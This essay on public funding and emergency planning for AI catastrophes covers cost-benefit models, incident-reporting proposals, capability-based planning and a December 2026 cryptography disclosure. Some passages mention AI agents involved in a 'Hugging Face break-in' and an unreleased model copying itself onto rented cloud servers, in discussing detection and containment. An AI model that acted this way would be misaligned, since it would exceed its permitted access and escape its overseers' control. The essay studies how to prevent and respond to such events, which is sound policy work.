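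After the anthrax letters of 2001, US federal health spending on preparing for biological attacks rose from about $300 million to nearly $3 billion in a year. Part of this money went to state and local health departments as grants. The grants started at about $940 million in 2002 and had fallen to about $670 million by 2017, a cut of roughly half after inflation. Trust for America's Health (2025), a non-profit group that campaigns for more public-health funding, credits the grants with building many of the laboratories and emergency systems that health departments rely on.

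Something similar is happening after Covid-19. Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel more than $12 billion in pandemic-era grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and emergency preparedness. It also proposed cutting the state and local preparedness grants by 52%, according to ASPPH, an association of public-health schools. Congress rejected many of the deepest cuts and kept the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at about $9.1 billion. But the CDC still lost capacity, because its staff had fallen by about 28% by May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

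By the summer of 2026 there was an Ebola outbreak in Africa, and a hantavirus outbreak had recently caused concern. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July the agencies estimated they needed $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat. That estimate was the agencies' professional judgment. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut resources for work historically done at the CDC and its sister agency by 31%.

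Other countries can't rely on international money to make up the shortfall. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) describes global funding for preparedness as fragmented and too small even before the United States, long the leading donor, disrupted the system.

Some of the decline in spending after a crisis is reasonable, because emergency spending should end when the emergency does. But the end of one pandemic doesn't make another less likely, so it is a mistake to lose people and factories that take years to replace.

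### What removing a 1% risk is worth

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a ratio, so Jones starts from the value of the lives at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Average output per person is about $85,000 a year, so if the risk falls within the next decade, removing it entirely would be worth up to about 12% of output in each of those ten years.

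But no policy would remove all of it, so the $100,000 has to be multiplied by the share of the risk that spending gets rid of. Jones splits this share into two parts. The first is how much of the risk could be removed with unlimited money. The second is how much of that removable part would disappear if society spent one full year's output on it. He sets both at 50% in his central case, which is a guess. Here is the best level of spending in his model under other guesses:

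| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| **Central case** | 15.8% |
| **Money can remove at most 20% of the risk** | 5.9% |
| **Money can remove up to 80%** | 20.8% |
| **A year's output removes 20% of the removable part** | 7.2% |
| **A year's output removes 80% of it** | 12.5% |
| **Either share is only 10%** | Nothing |

Very effective spending lowers the best total slightly, because society needs less of it to do the job.

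These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the central case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years' cost, the first dollar would bring about thirty cents of benefit instead of three dollars, and the best level of spending in the central case would be zero.

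The $100,000 figure is unaffected. The case for cheap precautions also stands, because the next billion dollars could do far more than Jones assumes if nobody has yet paid for the basics. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to guard against catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of people in the distant future.

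### What AI safety gets now

The pseudonymous forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), written with the help of AI, converts Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. It estimates that funding falls short by a factor of more than 1,000. If Jones's percentages are too high, so is this estimate.

Actual spending on AI safety is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their figures and some of the work also improves their products. The *State of AI Report 2025*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, put the combined budgets of 11 leading American AI safety organisations at about $133 million for that year. This excludes developers' own work and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has had about £66 million a year. The true total is certainly larger,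 but it is far below 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion.

At $10 million per life, spending $133 million is worthwhile if it saves about 13 lives on average, and spending ten times as much is worthwhile if it saves about 133. A 0.1% risk of human extinction means an expected loss of about 340,000 lives in the United States alone, so the larger budget would need to remove only about 1/2,500 of that risk. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the larger budget would need to remove about 1/25 of it.

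So even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has reason to support a budget several times the present one, provided the money does some good. It might not, because some safety research also makes models more capable, and a test that misses dangerous behaviour can make people overconfident.

### Will the money buy anything?

The high benefit-cost ratios for other hazards are weak evidence about AI. Engineers have long records of floods and can calculate how much water a wall will hold back. For AI, both the size of the risk and the effect of most precautions are in dispute. The known ratios also come from projects that somebody chose to fund or study, and they vary widely. The National Institute of Building Sciences found an average of 4:1 for strengthening existing buildings, but its ratios for different hazards range from 2:1 to 13:1. These figures do not justify claiming that AI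 preparedness returns fifteen dollars for every dollar spent. The political lesson applies more directly, since the benefits of AI precautions would also be widely shared and hard to see.

When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at training and emergency planning, they found no clear effect on later damage. The savings they found overall seem to have come from other preparedness spending, which included flood control and similar works. Their data covered only damage to property and crops, and training may mainly save lives, so this doesn't show that training is useless. But much of what governments might buy to prepare for an AI emergency would be plans and exercises, and the evidence is weakest for those.

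An unused plan isn't necessarily a waste, but a plan can also fail when it is needed, as Britain's influenza plan did during Covid-19. The United States spends nearly $900 million a year on two programmes that prepare hospitals and health departments for emergencies. Government auditors found that the country doesn't adequately track whether states and local areas could respond effectively, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026). Physical capacity can fail too. During the pandemic, Emergent BioSolutions had reserve contracts to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine but couldn't fulfil them because of cross-contamination.

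Glennerster and colleagues would address this by encouraging reserve factories to make other vaccines between pandemics. Regular production would reveal faults before an emergency, and they assume that rent from this use would cover 70% of the yearly upkeep. Regular customers might also protect the factories from neglect, because they would object if a government tried to close them. A team that investigates small AI incidents all year would have some of the same advantages over a plan that goes unused until an emergency.

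## What steady preparation for an AI catastrophe consists of

A plan for an AI emergency has to cover much the same jobs as a plan for a flood or an epidemic. Somebody has to notice the incident, tell the authorities, take charge, contain the harm and repair the damage, and everyone involved has to practise beforehand. RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies groups several of these jobs into detection, escalation and containment. China's Emergency Response Law covers four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Governments have probably made the most progress on reporting, which several now require by law, and the least on containing an AI system that has left its developer's computers.

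### Noticing an incident and reporting it

Developers are best placed to monitor their own systems, but they don't always do it. OpenAI had software that could have caught the Hugging Face break-in early but did not run it on the tests involved. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in Philadelphia.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines that recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of the inputs and outputs of generative AI services (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules still mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and if-then commitments like those that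 many Western developers publish. In both China and the West, few outsiders can check that a company's monitoring is switched on and would catch a serious incident.

Developers need to know which events to report. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a rule for this in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an extreme threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

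If a developer claims that its model can't help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit software flaws, and a customer shows that it can, that counts as an incident even if no attack has taken place. Counting such events avoids the wait for confirmed harm that Gomez and colleagues criticised in existing laws, and gives engineers a specific claim to check each event against. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover near misses.

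The developer would write the claims, though, and a vague claim is hard to weaken, so the agency would have to reject cases that are too vague. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, while most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had never released. Ortega mentions in a footnote that developers could also write such cases for internal use. After the events of 2026, that should be part of the main proposal.

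### Deciding who is in charge

A report is useful only if its recipient can act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reporting laws of the European Union, California and New York all assume that a government can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. None specifies how. The paper cites a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, which found that in each case officials built the networks they needed during the crisis rather than beforehand.

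Governments could fix this at little cost by naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis in advance and checking which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators it could call on, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. The United States has no obvious candidate. The Commerce Department handled the June order under an export law, and in December three different agencies issued the warning about cryptography described below. Britain has no body responsible for working out what government departments would need in an AI emergency.

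China looks better organised. Its emergency system has assigned responsibilities since the early 2000s, and its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The list shows how Chinese officials classify the danger, but even a clear chain of command can fail in practice, and no AI catastrophe has tested China's.

### Containing the harm

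While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, as OpenAI did once it understood what its agents were doing. Containment becomes harder when other people control the machines. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody has to detect the copy, one agency has to be in charge of the response, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. The shutdown proposals in Congress and California mainly address the legal power. Ortega would have a government agency coordinate the containment, which would at least settle who is in charge.

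If copies of an AI had spread around the world, no good options might be left. In another 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer considered last resorts such as a global internet shutdown and found none that looked dependable. Preparation for containment therefore focuses mostly on the first hours and days.

### Recovering and rehearsing

After an incident, somebody has to find the cause and make sure that other companies fix it too. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI asked them to, and they covered only one week of it. Ortega proposes giving a government agency the legal right to examine the model and the relevant documents. The agency could then require every developer with the same weakness to fix it, much as American aviation regulators can change the rules for all airlines after a crash. But if the agency misunderstood the cause, it would impose its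 mistake on the whole industry. The first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in was wrong or incomplete, so the agency should finish investigating before it issues permanent requirements.

Rehearsals have begun on a small scale. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two exercises with AI companies, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about security incidents that involve AI systems. Both efforts were mainly about cybersecurity. A fuller exercise would also test, for example, whether officials can reach someone at a cloud company on a Sunday who has the authority to act.

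Exercises only help if people fix the problems they find. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and found that its plans and capabilities were not sufficient. The government had not finished acting on the results when Covid-19 arrived.

### Britain's influenza plan

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. This was a sensible forecast, since influenza had caused several pandemics in the previous century. The government wrote its 2011 pandemic strategy around influenza and stored antiviral drugs. But a coronavirus caused the next pandemic. Influenza drugs didn't work against it, and the preparations had not anticipated that people could spread it before they had symptoms, or without ever having any. The public inquiry into Covid-19 found in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic,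 and that the government had virtually abandoned its strategy once the real one began.

The masks and gloves that the government had stored for influenza were still useful to hospitals, although there were too few. They would have helped in almost any epidemic, while the antiviral drugs were useful only if the forecast was right.

AI is even harder to forecast than disease. The main British risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. The official register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. The system can therefore leave out a sudden AI disaster even if officials do their jobs well.

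### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

Capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades, starts from what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose a planner expects one of ten kinds of crisis, and the likeliest has a 20% chance. Equipment made only for that crisis will be useless 80% of the time. If the other nine are equally likely, a team that can help in seven of those nine, but not in the likeliest, will be useful 62% of the time.

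Mengesha and colleagues apply this to AI in three steps. They first collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. For each group, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. The US government once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning without such a rule, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

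Next, they listed 65 things a government might need to do, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers five questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
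| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| How much would it help? | 1 to 3 |
| How much would it cost or harm other people? | 1 to 3 |

Last, the government picks a rule for deciding what to fund. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is needed, helps at least moderately and has no severe side effects. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. A government more worried about extinction could count only the worst scenarios, and one more worried about abuse could exclude any capability that harms bystanders.

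In the pilot, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that result holds up, governments with different attitudes to risk could start with the same investments. Twelve of the 13 capabilities the team rated generally needed preparation. Governments seemed better able to improvise against biological and cyber threats, for which they already have institutions, than against loss of control.

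Coordination almost automatically scores well for usefulness across scenarios, because every emergency needs some. But when the researchers counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis, mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32%. A government that funded only the top items on the no-regret list might therefore coordinate well but have no means of stopping a crisis.

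Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work together only 28% of the time. A response that depends on so many capabilities needs backups for them more than it needs additional capabilities.

These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself without a panel of outside experts. A complete assessment would cover 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, each judged by more than one person. Counting every scenario equally also amounts to a forecast, because adding five more cyberattacks to the library would make defences against cyberattacks look more valuable. The method doesn't show how much a government should spend on each capability or when to use it.

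The approach is practical, though, because officials could add AI scenarios to an existing exercise. In 2026 Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team try to find faults in the assessment. RAND's outline of a loss-of-control plan, published in October 2025, would be a good source for one group of scenarios, but it doesn't cover the other three groups.

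### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

An unexpected test of preparation came at the end of 2026. Cryptography protects things like bank logins, private messages and software updates. Most of the internet relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose replacements based on different mathematics. Other cryptographers spent years trying to break the proposals, and NIST published the first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024.

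Then AI systems found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography before anyone had built such a quantum computer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **27 October** | NIST publishes a timetable for abandoning the older methods |
| **30 November** | Anthropic publishes work on the mathematics behind the new standards |
| **2 December** | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use; the National Security Agency (NSA) urges a faster switch |
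| **3 December** | NIST says it remains confident in the new standards |
| **5 December** | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses |
| **6 December** | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on such research |

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government "promptly" but would not publish their methods or the exact dates, so outsiders can't verify the timing. They restricted access to the findings and brought forward the switch of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

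The official advice was urgent but not alarmed. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA addressed its own guidance mainly to operators of classified and military networks and their contractors (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It told operators to list where they use the older methods and deal with equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The head of Britain's agency also wanted organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

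Since nobody would name the affected methods, other people guessed. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told organisations to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves could be at risk, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). A report that RSA-2048 was unbroken wouldn't have reassured a careful investor, because Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, not RSA. But traders knew no more than the rest of the public, so the price fall isn't evidence of what the companies had found.

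The privacy expert Christopher Soghoian blames the secrecy for much of the alarm. He reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) that NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, said very little, while the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He fears that a rushed switch, like the Y2K repairs but without the years of planning and testing, will take important systems offline. His complaint about communication is convincing, but full disclosure could have given attackers the technique. Officials could have said which cryptographic methods to replace first without explaining how to break them.

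Preparation helped most by giving people replacement standards to switch to. NIST took about eight years to get from its first call for proposals to finished standards. If AI systems had found the same weaknesses in 2016, officials could have warned people but couldn't have told them what to install. Cryptographers had developed the standards to prepare for quantum computers, but the ability to replace a failing method was also useful against a danger from AI, which is what capability-based planning is supposed to achieve.

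A standard gives no protection until it is installed, and installation was much less advanced. In October NIST had published its timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It disallowed the older methods only after 2035, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Five weeks later, NIST (2026) was urging organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, and Soghoian reports that it will soon publish a tighter schedule.

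The new standards might also need replacing one day. Anthropic's work of 30 November weakened the mathematics behind two of them. It doesn't break either standard in practice and is unrelated to the secret findings, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. So the most durable preparation is probably crypto-agility, which means knowing where a system uses cryptography and being able to change it without rebuilding the whole system.

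Attackers may find the same weaknesses before most organisations have switched, or the switch itself may cause failures. If neither happens, some people will compare the episode to Y2K and say the danger was exaggerated. Quiggin looked at countries that did little about Y2K, but a similar comparison will be less informative this time, because a failed payroll system is obvious, while a spy who can read somebody's messages has every reason to hide it.

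### Could preparation do harm?

Companies and governments may treat a good emergency plan as permission to take more risks. A programme that cuts risk by 20% achieves nothing if it also encourages developers to take 25% more risk, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured this effect for AI. In the December statement, officials called for better defences and promised continued American leadership in AI, which is compatible with racing ahead. A government can limit this otherwise serious problem by barring developers from training or releasing a more capable model until they have shown in an exercise that they can contain the present one.

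No response plan can undo an irreversible loss. Zhang and colleagues compare emergency work to fire safety, and say they care more about fire-resistant buildings than about fire escapes. The comparison suits AI because containment works only if people can detect a problem, decide what to do and act before the damage becomes permanent. OpenAI took about a week on detection alone. If a dangerous system could do permanent damage in a day, even a 24-hour reporting deadline would be too slow. Cryptography has a smaller version of this problem, since anyone who has already recorded encrypted messages may be able to read them later, whatever protections their owners install now. For the fastest dangers, money spent on prevention or on keeping dangerous systems from existing will do more than money spent on response. But nobody knows in advance that a danger will be that fast, and most AI incidents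 so far have left time to act.

A government could also use the powers that stop a dangerous AI system to silence a critic or favour a company. Mengesha and colleagues make the concentration of power one of their four groups of scenarios, and their method lets planners rule out measures that harm bystanders. The June order showed that emergency powers need quick hearings and short time limits.

Days after the cryptography disclosure, the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at any findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. There is a reasonable case for keeping a method of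 attack away from criminals, but the NSA would learn of each weakness before the people who need to repair it. Because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, it might prefer to use the weakness. Soghoian adds that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If the rules go ahead, companies should have to tell NIST at the same time as the NSA, so that an agency with no interest in spying can start on the repair.
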